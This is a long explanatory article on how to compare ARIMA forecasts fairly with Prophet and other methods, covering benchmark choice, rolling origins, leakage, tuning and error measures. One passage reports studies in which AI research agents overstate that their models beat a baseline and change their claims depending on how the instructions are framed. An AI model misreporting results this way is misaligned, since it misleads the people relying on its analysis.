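On monthly tourism data, the fixed ARIMA(2,1,2) had a MASE of 2.91, which is 2.4 times automatic ARIMA's 1.22. This is probably mainly because ARIMA(2,1,2) has no seasonal terms and tourism is highly seasonal. A researcher who used the fixed model as the "ARIMA" benchmark could report a 54% lower error just by repeating last year's figures. On the monthly M1 and M3 series, the fixed model's error was 38% and 33% higher than automatic ARIMA's.

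The fixed models also show what happens without differencing. In every row, MA(1), whose forecasts return to the series mean after one step, came last, and AR(1), whose forecasts return more slowly, came second to last. Makridakis and Hibon's good results for low orders are consistent with this, since AR(1) here was applied to data whose trends and seasonal patterns had not been removed. Moving from ARMA(1,1) to ARIMA(2,1,2) reduced the error on quarterly tourism data from 3.74 to 2.10, but p, d and q all changed at once, so the table cannot show how much of the reduction came from d.

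Among procedures that can include seasonal terms and differencing, the differences are far smaller. MetaARIMA's error was lower than automatic ARIMA's in seven of the nine rows, ranging from 7.6% lower on quarterly M3 and quarterly tourism data to 0.9% higher on quarterly M1 data. Searching the same set of models more thoroughly also improves accuracy little. *Methods for Automatic Selection of ARIMA Models in Software R* compared the stepwise and exhaustive searches on 2,829 M3 series and found that their average accuracy was the same on yearly and quarterly data, while the exhaustive search was slightly more accurate on monthly data.

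MetaARIMA's average rank improved as it considered more candidates, up to about 30, and then got worse. Cerqueira and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. Another possible reason is that the candidates can differ in d and D, and AICc can't be used to choose between values of these. A longer shortlist creates more opportunities for this limitation to affect which model is selected.

The study also reports that MetaARIMA processes 65.7% fewer observations than automatic ARIMA when selecting models for the monthly M3 series (4,847,310 against 14,140,044). The larger number is exactly 94 times the 150,426 training observations in the collection, which is the total if automatic ARIMA fits 94 models to every series. That assumption doesn't affect the accuracy figures, but 94 is only the maximum, both in *R/newarima2.R* and in StatsForecast, which Cerqueira and colleagues used. Nixtla's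 documentation describes the setting as the "number of models considered in stepwise search", which is easy to misread as a fixed count. MetaARIMA's total equals about 32 passes over the training data, so it saves work only if automatic ARIMA fits more than 32 models to an average series.

On the monthly data, Cerqueira and colleagues also tested three time-series foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on many series and applied to new ones without further training.

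| Data | MetaARIMA | Automatic ARIMA | Chronos-2 | Moirai 2 | TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 monthly | 0.871 | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.882 | 0.899 |
| M3 monthly | 0.714 | 0.737 | 0.693 | 0.694 | 0.723 |
| Tourism monthly | 1.166 | 1.217 | 1.166 | 1.250 | 1.359 |

The choice of ARIMA procedure changes some of the rankings. Chronos-2 had the lowest error on M1 and M3 and tied with MetaARIMA on tourism data, where automatic ARIMA trailed Chronos-2 by 4%. On M1, automatic ARIMA was less accurate than Chronos-2, Moirai 2 and TimesFM, while MetaARIMA was less accurate than only Chronos-2. Cerqueira and colleagues write that MetaARIMA outperforms both Moirai 2 and TimesFM, but Moirai 2 had a lower error on M3, at 0.694 against 0.714.

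MetaARIMA performed less well on yearly data, where AutoTheta beat it in all three collections. Cerqueira and colleagues suggest that 50 configurations leave little room for improvement and that short yearly series contain too little information to choose well among them. They say AutoETS was also better on yearly data, but their figures show this only for M3. They warn that the learned selection may not carry over to very different data, such as financial series or products that sell only occasionally. The grid omits d = 2. It also never varies the constant for given orders, so the results can't show how much a drift term matters. Cerqueira and colleagues scored each test series from a single forecast origin.

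### Plausible and unsuitable specifications

On monthly tourism data, the ARIMA models in the table have MASE values from 1.17 to 5.02. The highest value comes from MA(1), which no competent analyst would choose after looking at a chart of monthly tourist numbers, so the fourfold range is a misleading measure of how much specification matters. If only MetaARIMA and automatic ARIMA count as reasonable procedures, the range is 1.17 to 1.22.

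Other fields distinguish between these two kinds of range. In a multiverse analysis, researchers repeat their analysis under every reasonable combination of choices. In an extreme bounds analysis, they look for the smallest and largest estimates that any combination can produce. *IPMAN* (2026) treats this difference in purpose as important, even though the procedures are similar. For ARIMA, a range over plausible specifications measures analyst uncertainty, which is how much the result depends on choices that competent analysts could make differently. Including obviously unsuitable models exaggerates that uncertainty.

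Whether a specification is plausible depends on the series. ARIMA(2,1,2) has no seasonal terms, so it is a poor choice for monthly tourism data. On yearly tourism data, which have no seasonal pattern, it scored 3.64, almost the same as automatic ARIMA's 3.63. For the shop's daily sales, every plausible model needs to represent the weekly pattern, but analysts could reasonably disagree about whether to difference once or not at all, and whether past growth justifies a drift term. These choices have little effect on tomorrow's forecast but a large effect on the forecast for late December, so the plausible range usually widens with the horizon.

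The analyst has to decide which specifications are plausible before seeing the test errors. Dropping the ones that scored badly would make the range look narrow regardless of the true uncertainty. It would also remove good models, since even the best average performers in the MetaARIMA study failed on some series. It is reasonable to exclude a specification if, for example, it leaves out a known seasonal cycle or its residuals still show a clear weekly pattern.

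Unsuitable specifications occur in practice, for instance when someone leaves a program's seasonal period at 1. Their forecast errors help us judge how weak a published benchmark may have been, but not how much careful analysts would disagree.

### When several analysts forecast the same data

Researchers can also measure analyst uncertainty directly by giving the same data to several people. In an early example, the M-Competition's expert analyst built Box-Jenkins models by hand for 111 of the 1,001 series, spending about an hour on each. Makridakis and Hibon found that an automatic program's forecasts were about as accurate as the analyst's. Lusk and Neves, in *A comparative arima analysis of the 111 series of the makridakis competition*, independently built another set of models for the same series. They measured accuracy one step ahead, where differences in d and the constant have had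 little time to build up.

Petropoulos, Kourentzes and colleagues (2018), in *Judgmental selection of forecasting models*, ran a much larger experiment with exponential smoothing. Their 693 participants, mostly students but including 90 practitioners, forecast the same 32 monthly series by choosing among four models, with or without a trend and with or without seasonality. Individual scores ranged from 32% to 83%, on a scale from 0% for always choosing the least accurate model to 100% for always choosing the most accurate.

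These large differences in score produced small differences in average error. Petropoulos and colleagues estimated that MASE, which averaged about 1, had a standard deviation of 0.031 between participants and 0.555 between series, about 18 times as large. The unexplained standard deviation was 0.260, which includes the effect of a particular person's choice on a particular series. Choosing the wrong model can therefore matter a good deal for one series, but over 32 series most people's good and bad choices roughly cancel out. Participants also chose from only four models, all sensible for some series, so they could not make the worst mistakes that ARIMA software allows.

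Automatic selection was not much more dependable. When Petropoulos and colleagues applied the same four models to all 1,428 monthly M3 series, the one with the lowest AIC was the most accurate in 36% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

More recent experiments use AI agents, language models that write and run their own analysis code, because they can easily repeat an analysis many times. *CastWorld* (2026) gave 15 language models the same forecasting tools and 25 datasets, and their forecasts still differed in quality. Some agents had nearly identical errors but had worked in quite different ways. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026), agents built forecasting models for the same financial data and staked money on them. They earned a return of 2.2% when running on GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.1% on Kimi K3 and 20.2% on Claude Opus 5.5. Better predictions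 accounted for most of the Opus agents' lead over the Sol agents. Neither experiment isolates the effect of the choice of ARIMA settings.

Analysts can also disagree about whether a method has beaten its benchmark. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave four AI agents the same samples of simulated monthly stock returns and eight candidate predictors. None of the predictors had any value in 110 of the samples. The agents expected their own model to beat the historical average in 16% to 44% of these 110 samples, depending on the agent, while a conventional statistical test gave a false positive in 8%.

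Liu then added one sentence to the instructions for three of the agents, telling them to report success only if the evidence passed a 5% significance test that accounted for everything they had tried. Their false alarm rates fell to between 0% and 3%, but they missed more real signals. When a weak predictor existed, the agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 detected it in 45% of samples, down from 74%, and the one running on GPT-6.1 Sol in 6%, down from 59%. In another experiment, GPT-6.1 Terra claimed success in 34% of samples after reading a sentence saying that such forecasts were very unlikely to work, and in 87% after reading one saying that earlier research had found a genuine signal.

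Studies that estimate an effect, rather than forecast, show how much can depend on one decision. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 agents analysed the same stock market data, and for some questions a single choice explained up to 95% of the variance between their answers. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a decline of 4.6%. Both measures are valid in the existing literature. Whether to model seasonality may similarly affect ARIMA's measured accuracy on monthly data, although leaving it out is much harder to defend than either measure of volume.

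Checking the analyses for quality does not remove the disagreement. In an experiment by Bertran and colleagues, described in *ForkSCOPE* (2026), 86% of the agents' reports passed an independent AI review of their methods, but the conclusions still varied about as much as in comparable studies with human analysts. About a third of the 1,120 items that the researchers recovered from the analyses did not fit their list of expected choices, and at least one unlisted decision changed a conclusion.

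A written specification leaves some choices open. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) gave AI agents the documented method of one human team that had studied whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, and let the agents depart from it where they thought it necessary. Their estimates differed because each agent made its own decisions about details missing from the team's report.

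## What must be equal for a comparison to be fair?

For a comparison of ARIMA with Prophet to be fair, both methods must start their forecasts at the same times, have the same information at those times, get the same amount of tuning and follow the same rule when a fit fails. If any of these differs, the results reflect that difference as well as the difference in forecasting ability. Documenting every ARIMA setting does not remove this problem. The choice of series also matters, because a method can suit some kinds of data better than others.

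### The same origins and horizons

A random walk shows how much the horizon matters. Each day's value is the previous day's value plus an unpredictable change, so the best forecast for any future day is the latest known value. After 30 days, the error is the sum of 30 independent changes. Their variances add, so the typical error is √30, or about 5.5, times the one-day error. If a price typically moves by 2 a day, the error will be about 2 for a forecast one day ahead and about 11 for a forecast 30 days ahead.

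Suppose a researcher gives a new method each day's actual price before it forecasts the next day, but makes ARIMA forecast all 30 days from one origin. Both methods repeat the latest price available to them, and daily price changes are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The new method's root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) would be about 2. ARIMA's would be about 2 × √15.5, or 7.9, because its expected squared error grows in proportion to the number of days ahead, which averages 15.5. The researcher could report a 75% lower error even though both methods use the same forecasting rule.

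The new method would also look very accurate on a chart, because its forecasts follow the actual prices one day late. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) warn in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that people notice the small horizontal distance between two such curves, while the error is the vertical distance.

The horizon matters less for a series that returns to an average. In the first shop model, with one lag and φ = 0.6, the error never exceeds 1.25 times the one-day error.

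Even when both methods forecast the whole path from the same origin, a single average can hide how their errors differ by horizon. The textbook section *12.9 One-step forecasts on test data* points out that a test set of 20 observations combines errors from 1 to 20 steps ahead, which usually have different variances. On a random walk, the distant errors dominate the average. Hewamalage and colleagues add that short-term fluctuations may determine a one-step forecast but be irrelevant 400 steps ahead, where trend and seasonality matter most. Reporting errors separately by horizon is therefore better, but a test from one origin provides only one error per horizon.

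### Rolling-origin evaluation

In a rolling-origin evaluation, the analyst repeats the test from several successive origins and averages the errors, so the result depends less on one season. A single origin of 2 October would test the shop's forecasts only on the last quarter, and a method that handles Christmas well could win despite poor forecasts for the rest of the year.

The shop's analyst could start with an origin of 31 December 2024, forecast the next 90 days, and repeat this every 25 days until the origin reaches 2 October 2025. This gives 12 origins, 12 errors at each horizon and test periods that together cover all of 2025. Moving the origin by 28 days would be a mistake, because every one-day-ahead forecast would fall on the same weekday. The 90-day test periods overlap, so the 12 origins provide less evidence than 12 separate tests would.

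The analyst also has to decide whether to keep forecasting when fewer actual values remain than the longest horizon needs. Documentation from the R Project gives an example with eight origins and horizons of up to three steps. If the procedure stops while three actual values remain, each horizon gets eight forecasts. If it continues to the end of the data, there are eight one-step, seven two-step and six three-step forecasts, so an average over all of them gives more weight to the shortest horizon. Either choice is fair if both methods use it.

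The training data can grow with each origin (an expanding window) or keep a constant length by dropping the oldest days (a rolling window). Hewamalage and colleagues note that the choice makes little difference to methods that barely use the distant past, such as exponential smoothing. It can matter more for Prophet, which estimates its yearly curve from the whole training period. A one-year window would give it only one example of each Christmas.

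### The same information

For the shop's daily sales, Prophet uses the weekly cycle, the yearly cycle and the analyst's list of holidays, while an ARIMA model with a period of 7 uses only the sales and the weekly cycle. If Prophet then forecasts December better, nobody can tell whether its model is better or whether it did better because the holiday list included Christmas.

Setting ARIMA's seasonal period to 365 does not solve this. According to OTexts' *9.5 Dynamic harmonic regression*, R's ARIMA functions usually run out of memory when the period is above about 200. Seasonal differencing would also compare each day with the same day a year earlier, without requiring the yearly pattern to be smooth. *A Fourier based dynamic harmonic regression framework* (2026) reports that seasonal ARIMA with a period of 365 failed to converge on daily minimum temperatures in Melbourne. A model with four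 pairs of Fourier terms and ARIMA errors converged and reduced the mean absolute error from 3.07 °C to 2.04 °C.

This combination is a regression whose errors follow an ARIMA model. For the shop it has a straight trend, a yearly curve F(t), holiday effects H(t) and a remainder n(t):

y(t) = β0 + β1 t + F(t) + H(t) + n(t)

F(t) = the sum, for k = 1 to K, of ak sin(2πkt/365.25) + bk cos(2πkt/365.25)

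H(t) = the sum of γj xj(t) over all holidays j

Here xj(t) is 1 on holiday j and 0 on every other day. The remainder follows a seasonal ARIMA model with a period of 7, which captures the weekly pattern and the influence of recent sales:

(1 − φ1 B − … − φp B^p) (1 − Φ1 B^7 − … − ΦP B^(7P)) (1 − B)^d (1 − B^7)^D n(t) = (1 + θ1 B + … + θq B^q) (1 + Θ1 B^7 + … + ΘQ B^(7Q)) e(t)

Any differencing removes β0 from the model, and it also removes β1 if d + D = 2. The University of New Mexico lecture slides *Dynamic regression models* show the simpler case with ARIMA(1,1,1) errors.

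Fourier terms alone aren't enough because they allow only for regular seasonality, as *12.1 Weekly, daily and sub-daily data* notes. Black Friday, for example, fell on 24 November in 2023 and 29 November in 2024. If the shop sold about 300 more items than normal on both days, the regression estimates γ at about 300 and adds this amount to the forecast for 28 November 2025. A model without the indicator misses those 300 items, which alone adds about 3 to the average error over the 90 test days.

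With K = 10, this ARIMA model can fit the same yearly curves as Prophet's default. The one real disadvantage OTexts gives for Fourier terms is that the yearly pattern can't change over time. Prophet's yearly curve is fixed too, so this is no reason to leave Fourier terms out of the ARIMA model when comparing it with Prophet.

The regressors may contain only what the analyst would have known at the forecast origin. Holiday dates are known in advance, but most other inputs aren't. OTexts' *12.1 Complex seasonality* forecasts electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria from the temperature, the working-day calendar and three sets of Fourier terms. Because future temperatures are unknown, the example repeats those of the last two days. A test that used the actual temperatures would make the model look more accurate than it could be in use.

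### A baseline with older information

Some studies give ARIMA less information on purpose. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LiveMacroEval, a test in which four language-model agents with web search estimate 16 US economic indicators before their official release. The agents revise their estimates every hour for weeks or months, while the ARIMA baseline makes one forecast for each indicator at the start and does not update it. Zhao and colleagues say they wanted a "frozen reference" against which to measure the agents' estimates.

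This design can show whether the agents improve on a forecast made from past values alone, but not whether they forecast better than ARIMA from the same information. On 8 April 2026, for example, GPT-5's estimate of March inflation jumped from about 2.7% to about 3% around the time of a petroleum report and the publication of Federal Reserve minutes, neither of which the ARIMA baseline could use.

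Refitting the baseline every hour would have helped little, because a monthly series rarely gains a new value during the forecasting period. A fairer statistical competitor would need other inputs, such as petrol prices. Zhao and colleagues separately compared the agents with the Cleveland Fed's inflation model, which uses oil and petrol prices. The model earned more than all four agents in simulated betting on consumer prices.

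The ARIMA baseline may also have started with older data than necessary. Zhao and colleagues fitted it to the data file "immediately preceding the target month". For March inflation, a file from before March would not contain February's figure, which was already public when the agents started at the end of March.

The study also has a much smaller timing mismatch that puts the agents at a disadvantage. As a robustness check, Zhao and colleagues scored each agent's last five estimates instead of only the final one. GPT-5's score fell from +0.004 to −0.010, where 0 means as good as the consensus of professional economists. The researchers attribute the drop to the agents' older information, since some estimates were about six hours old while economists could submit theirs in the last hour or two. The same argument applies more strongly to a baseline that is weeks old.

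### The same rule for updating models

When the forecast origin moves forward, the analyst can update an ARIMA model, re-estimate it or reselect it. Updating applies the existing equation to the new sales data without changing the coefficients. Re-estimating keeps the orders but fits the coefficients again. Reselecting repeats the whole search, so the orders can change too. Hyndsight's *Variations on rolling forecasts* gives R code for each. Re-estimation tests one specification, while reselection tests the automatic procedure, whose average error may come from several different models.

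A fair comparison between ARIMA and Prophet requires refitting both at every forecast origin. Adding new sales without refitting would be unfair, because only ARIMA's forecasts would respond to the new sales. Prophet has no terms for recent sales or errors, so unless the analyst refits it, it makes the same forecast for Christmas on 24 December as on 2 October.

Re-estimation can also change the specification by accident. The code in Hyndsight passes only the six orders to the new fit. R's Arima function leaves out a drift term unless the user requests one, so if the original search chose a drift, the refitted model omits it without warning. At a horizon of 90 days, losing the drift could easily change the forecasts more than the new coefficients do.

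In *Flowz*, Vercellino (2026) avoids this problem by keeping any mean or drift term along with the orders. The study uses daily prices of 24 US stocks to test whether a model trained on a forecasting method's past errors can improve that method's forecasts. For each stock, auto.arima chose non-seasonal orders from the first 200 prices, which end in October 2016. At each of 104 later origins, from December 2021 to February 2026, the program kept these orders but re-estimated the coefficients on all prices to date. The last origin had 2,541 prices, so the orders were based on the first 8% of them.

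This comparison is fair for the study's own question, because the plain and corrected ARIMA forecasts use the same orders, origins and horizons. It is weaker evidence about how well ARIMA can forecast stock prices, since reselecting the orders might have produced better ones.

Vercellino followed a different rule for the corrections, training them on forecast errors up to October 2019 and never updating them. At horizons of 40 to 160 trading days, the Flowz correction made ARIMA's forecasts 21% worse on a score for the whole predicted distribution. This could be partly because the correction was out of date. But age alone does not make a correction harmful, since an equally old one improved the forecasts of EWMA, a simple method that extends recent price changes, by 31%.

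### The same data handling

The analyst should give both methods the same raw data and score them on the same actual values. The steps in between can differ, because differencing or taking logarithms may be part of a method, but they may use only data from before the forecast origin. If the analyst smooths the whole series with a centred seven-day average before splitting it, the smoothed value for 2 October uses sales from 3, 4 and 5 October. Training data that end on 2 October would then include information about the sales the methods are meant to forecast. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that decomposing or normalising the whole series before the split causes the same problem.

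Information can also leak through the timing of the data. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a one-day-ahead model that uses a summary of the whole current day. The summary isn't ready until midnight, so people who work from 9 to 5 see the forecast only on the day it is for. A competing model that had to produce its forecast by 5 pm would have a harder task.

They also object to the claim that ARIMA can handle trends and changing levels while machine-learning models can't. ARIMA does this by differencing the data, which an analyst can also do for any other method. If only ARIMA uses differenced data, the comparison may show little more than the value of differencing.

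### A stated rule for failed fits

Suppose ARIMA fails to fit at two of the shop's 12 origins, both in difficult periods. At the other ten its average error is 40, while Prophet's is 42. At the two difficult origins Prophet's error is 70 and a seasonal naive forecast's is 90. The ranking depends on the rule for failures:

| Rule | ARIMA | Prophet |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the two origins for ARIMA only | 40.0 | 46.7 |
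| Drop them for both methods | 40.0 | 42.0 |
| Use the seasonal naive forecast where ARIMA fails | 48.3 | 46.7 |

Dropping the periods where ARIMA fails from its score alone is unfair. It is fair to drop them from both methods' scores, but the result then applies only to easier periods. The third rule shows what a user would experience if they would fall back on the seasonal naive forecast in practice.

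Vercellino states such a rule. When a fit fails, the program uses the EWMA forecast instead, in both the plain and corrected versions. Readers still need to know how often this happened. At 160 trading days, EWMA's average score was 64.8 and ARIMA's was 18.3 (lower is better), so five failures at 104 origins would raise ARIMA's average by about 2.

### Comparable tuning, on data outside the test

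If a researcher tries ten versions of a new method and only one ARIMA model, the new method has ten chances to score well by luck. Suppose the ARIMA model and all ten versions have a long-run average error of 40 items a day. On a particular test period, the versions' measured errors differ by chance, with a standard deviation of 3. If these errors are independent and roughly normal, the lowest of the ten will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations below 40, or 35.4. The researcher could then report an improvement of more than 11% over an equally good ARIMA model. With 100 versions, the lowest error would average about 32.5.

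In practice the errors aren't independent, because every version forecasts the same days. If each pair has a correlation of 0.9, the expected advantage of the best of ten falls from 1.5 to about 0.5 standard deviations, or 1.5 items a day. Trying ten versions of each method doesn't necessarily make the comparison fair, because the method whose errors vary more between versions gains more from picking the best one.

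The solution is to choose the settings on a separate validation period. The shop's analyst could fit every version on data up to 4 July 2025 and compare the forecasts for the 90 days from 5 July to 2 October. The analyst would then refit the most accurate version on all data up to 2 October and score it once on the final 90 days. Since this validation period doesn't include Christmas, it would be better to average results over several earlier origins, including one in autumn 2024. In a rolling-origin test, the choice at each origin may depend only on results available by then.

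When the horizon is long, a forecast made near the end of the training period can have its target in the next period. In the Flowz study, Vercellino removed 82 of 300 candidate origins because their 160-day targets crossed a boundary between periods.

Choosing the validation days at random is riskier. Hewamalage and colleagues find random cross-validation acceptable for purely autoregressive models whose errors are not autocorrelated, and useful when a series is short. With Prophet, it would test how well the model fills gaps instead of how well it forecasts, because Prophet could fit its trend to known sales on both sides of each missing day. The settings that fill gaps best may be poor at predicting 90 days ahead.

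*Can we create a ‘race to the top’ for weather forecasts* (October 2026), which gives guidance on forecasts for small farmers, asks developers to describe how they separated training and test data and what model selection or fine-tuning they did on the test data. In its cautionary example, a group trains a model on the years 2000 to 2020 and reports good results for 2021 to 2025, which it calls a held-out test set. A funder pays to distribute the forecasts, but they perform much worse in operation.

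Tuning also includes choosing the error measure each method minimises during fitting. Hewamalage and colleagues criticise studies that score every method by mean absolute error but train only their own method to minimise it, while the competitors minimise squared errors. They also cite work in which such a mismatch made little difference to accuracy, so this is probably a smaller problem than a missing seasonal pattern.

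### Default settings, equal budgets or expert use?

Researchers disagree about how much tuning is fair. Some argue that each method should run with its software's default settings. Ebrahim and colleagues defend this approach for their comparison of classical methods with TimesFM-3, a time-series foundation model from Google. They tuned nothing by hand and used automatic model selection for each classical method, which they call "the comparison a practitioner faces". Default settings also leave researchers less room to favour their own method. But a default can be a bad choice that any trained user would change, such as a seasonal period of 1 for daily sales.

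Even Ebrahim and colleagues chose some settings themselves. They gave the classical methods the correct seasonal period but gave TimesFM-3 only the raw data, arguing that analysts usually know when their data are monthly. They also froze their protocol on 8 September 2026, before producing any forecasts, and recorded later departures from it. Freezing the protocol first matters because researchers who have already seen the results can easily find a reason to call a default unreasonable.

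Another position is that each method should get the same tuning budget. This helps someone who has, say, one day for tuning and wants to know which method will benefit most. But it is hard to decide how to measure the budget. A single call to auto.arima may fit 94 models, while a default Prophet run fits one, and neither takes any of the analyst's time. Giving each method twenty trials could still lead to very different computing times, and the trials help a method only if they cover the settings that matter for it.

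The third view is that each method should be applied as well as an expert could apply it. Hewamalage and colleagues complain that even papers that won awards from leading AI conferences and journals have compared new methods with non-seasonal models on seasonal data. Ebrahim and colleagues report a similar criticism, that foundation-model studies often use poorly tuned classical methods instead of the combinations that win forecasting competitions. Expert use is the right standard for a claim about what ARIMA can achieve, but the result depends on the expert and may not help a company without one.

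These positions concern different questions, so a study can be fair by one standard and unfair by another. For example, Taylor and Letham's test of Prophet against automatic procedures was a fair comparison of default settings but not of expert use.

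## Which error measures and tests can support a ranking?

When two methods have forecast the same days from the same information, the analyst has to summarize their errors in a few numbers, and the choice of measure can decide which method ranks first. A statistical test can show whether the top-ranked method's lead is larger than chance would produce, but only if the errors meet the test's assumptions.

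### Five measures on one series

Write y(t) for the actual value and f(t) for the forecast, and take each mean over the test data unless stated otherwise. The mean absolute error (MAE), root mean squared error (RMSE), MAPE, its "symmetric" variant sMAPE, and MASE are then

MAE = mean of |y(t) − f(t)|

RMSE = square root of the mean of (y(t) − f(t))²

MAPE = mean of 100 |y(t) − f(t)| / |y(t)|

sMAPE = mean of 200 |y(t) − f(t)| / (|y(t)| + |f(t)|)

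MASE = MAE / (mean of |y(t) − y(t−m)| over the training data)

In MASE, m is the seasonal period, or 1 for a series without seasonality.

Suppose the shop sells 50, 70, 40, 60 and 50 umbrellas on five training days, then 20, 40, 50, 60 and 130 on five test days. It rained heavily on the last test day. Each of three methods uses one constant forecast for all five test days. With m = 1, MASE is the MAE divided by 20, because the training sales changed by an average of 20 a day.

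| Measure | Always 40 | Always 50 | Always 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 28.0 | 26.0 | 28.0 |
| RMSE | 42.4 | 38.7 | 37.4 |
| MAPE | 44.5% | 50.6% | 64.8% |
| sMAPE | 47.0% | 43.0% | 46.4% |
| MASE | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.40 |

The lowest forecast wins on MAPE, the highest on RMSE, and the middle one on the other three.

The middle forecast is also the naive forecast, because it repeats the last training value. Its MASE is 1.30 rather than 1 because the denominator covers forecasts one day ahead in the training period, while the numerator covers forecasts up to five days ahead in a test period that included a rainstorm. A MASE above 1 therefore doesn't show that a method was less accurate than the naive forecast on the test data. To judge that, readers need to compare the method's MASE with the naive forecast's. Hewamalage and colleagues add that MASE values from tests with different horizons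 are not comparable unless each denominator uses the same horizon as its test.

### Percentage errors

If the actual value is 50 and the forecast is 100, the percentage error is 100%, but if the two values are swapped, it is only 50%. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, point out that the percentage error is at most 100% when a forecast is too low but has no upper limit when it is too high. (This assumes that forecasts can't be negative.) MAPE therefore favours methods that forecast low. In the umbrella example, 40 has the lowest MAPE of any constant forecast, even though it is a third below average sales.

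MAPE also gives little weight to peaks. The middle forecast missed the wet day by 80 umbrellas, a 62% error, and the quietest day by 30, a 150% error. A shop worried about running out of stock would give more weight to the error on the wet day.

On a day with no sales, the percentage error is infinite, or undefined if the forecast is also zero. Some programs leave such days out of the average, so errors on them don't count. Percentage errors also require a scale with a meaningful zero. An error of 1 °C on a day of 2 °C is 50%, but in kelvins it is 0.4%.

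sMAPE treats the two cases of 50 and 100 alike, at 67% each. But it introduces another asymmetry. When the actual value is 100, a forecast of 50 costs 67% and a forecast of 150 only 40%, so sMAPE favours methods that forecast high. If the actual value is zero, every forecast other than zero scores the maximum of 200%, however close it is. *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information* (2026) rejects sMAPE for reasons of this kind and scores its forecasts by MASE alone.

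Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed MASE because of such failures. They tried many measures on three real series, including monthly stock returns for Disney and sales of a lubricant, and only MASE gave usable values for all three. MASE fails only if every training value is the same, which makes its denominator zero. It can still mislead after a sudden change in the series, because the training period no longer shows how large an error is normal.

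### Medians, means and logarithms

MAE and RMSE ranked the umbrella forecasts differently because a different forecast minimizes each. Raising a forecast by one adds one to the absolute error on every day with lower sales and subtracts one on every day with higher sales, so MAE is lowest at the median, here 50, with half the days on each side. RMSE squares the errors, which gives more weight to days when sales are far from the forecast, and it is lowest at the mean, here 60.

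Whether to forecast the mean or the median depends on how the shop uses the forecast. If it needs the total for the five days, five times the mean gives the correct 300, while five times the median gives 250. For a spare part that sells on three days in ten, the median is zero, so a method that always forecasts zero can have the lowest MAE and still be useless for ordering stock.

Some researchers conclude that each measure needs its own forecast, so scoring one forecast by several measures is a mistake. In practice, the measures often conflict less than this view implies. *ModelRadar* (Cerqueira et al., 2025) reports that most measures agree on the best model when the sample is large enough. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend using several measures as a check but choosing one as the main measure.

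The same distinction matters when an analyst fits a model to the logarithm of sales. Suppose the model's forecast of log sales is μ, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ. Exponentiating gives exp(μ), which is the median of sales. The mean is

exp(μ + σ²/2)

With σ = 0.3, the mean is exp(0.045) = 1.046 times the median. If the median forecast is 500 items a day, the mean is 523, and over 90 days the two totals differ by about 2,070 items. For other transformations, R-bloggers' *The forecast mean after back-transformation* (2014) approximates the mean as f(μ) + σ²f″(μ)/2, where f reverses the transformation. For the logarithm, this approximation puts the mean 4.5% above the median, compared with the exact 4.6%.

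The gap between the mean and the median usually widens with the forecast horizon. If log sales follow a random walk with a daily standard deviation of 0.05, the mean exceeds the median by 0.1% one day ahead and by 12% 90 days ahead.

Exponentiating a forecast of log sales typically gives the median of sales rather than the mean unless the software corrects it. R's fable package makes this correction automatically, while SAS's *Forecasting Process Details* describes a setting that lets the user choose the mean or the median. Without the correction, an ARIMA model on logged sales is at a disadvantage on RMSE against a Prophet model fitted to unlogged sales, which aims at the mean. *Identifying and overcoming transformation bias in forecasting models* reports models whose errors averaged close to zero in logarithms but whose forecasts were much too low once exponentiated. Errors should be measured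 after converting forecasts back to sales, since a percentage error in log sales is not a percentage error in sales.

### Averaging over many series

When a test covers many series, the analyst also has to decide how much weight to give each one. Suppose the shop sells 10,000 loaves of bread and 100 umbrellas in the test period, and a method's absolute errors total 500 loaves and 50 umbrellas. The percentage errors are 5% and 50%, which average 27.5%. Dividing total errors by total sales instead gives a pooled error of 550 / 10,100, or 5.4%. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a system that forecasts pharmaceutical sales, calls for both figures, because the average describes a typical series and the pooled figure describes the whole volume. With either the pooled figure or a plain average of MAEs, bread would almost entirely determine which method wins.

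MASE puts series on a common scale, but a few can still dominate the average. If a product's sales barely changed in the training data, its denominator is tiny, which can make its MASE very large. If 99 series have a MASE of 1 and one has a MASE of 30, the average is 1.29. Short histories also make the denominator unreliable. With 24 months of data, it is calculated from only 12 year-on-year differences. For one of the seasonal processes that Ebrahim and colleagues simulated, the denominator's standard deviation across series was a third of its average. This unreliability affects the ratio of two methods' errors less, because both have the same denominator.

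Average ranks avoid the problem of scale by ignoring the size of the errors, so they can hide a very large error on one series. For example, if ARIMA has a MASE of 0.9 on four series and 2.4 on the fifth, while Prophet has 1.0 on all five, ARIMA has the better average rank (1.2 against 1.8), but its average MASE is 20% higher.

A method's average rank also depends on which other methods are in the comparison. Suppose ARIMA beats Prophet on three series out of five, so ARIMA's average rank is 1.4 and Prophet's is 1.6. A researcher then adds a variant of Prophet that is slightly less accurate on every series. On the two series where Prophet wins, the variant comes second and ARIMA comes third. ARIMA's average rank worsens to 1.8 while Prophet's stays at 1.6, so Prophet now leads although neither method's forecasts have changed.

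### Prediction intervals

An 80% prediction interval should contain about 80% of the actual values. Coverage alone can't show that an interval is good, because a wide enough interval can contain every value. NFIDD's *Forecast evaluation* notes that predicting "anything can happen" may be correct but isn't very useful. Coverage is even harder to interpret in short tests, because a perfectly calibrated 95% interval has a 36% chance of containing all of 20 independent values.

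The pinball loss scores a forecast of a quantile, the value that sales should stay below with probability τ. If q is the forecast quantile, the loss is

τ (y − q) if y is at or above q

(1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q

Under the pinball loss with τ = 0.9, a forecast of q = 100 has a loss of 0.9 × 20 = 18 if actual sales are 120, and 0.1 × 20 = 2 if they are 80. The expected loss is lowest when sales have a one in ten chance of exceeding q. For τ = 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error.

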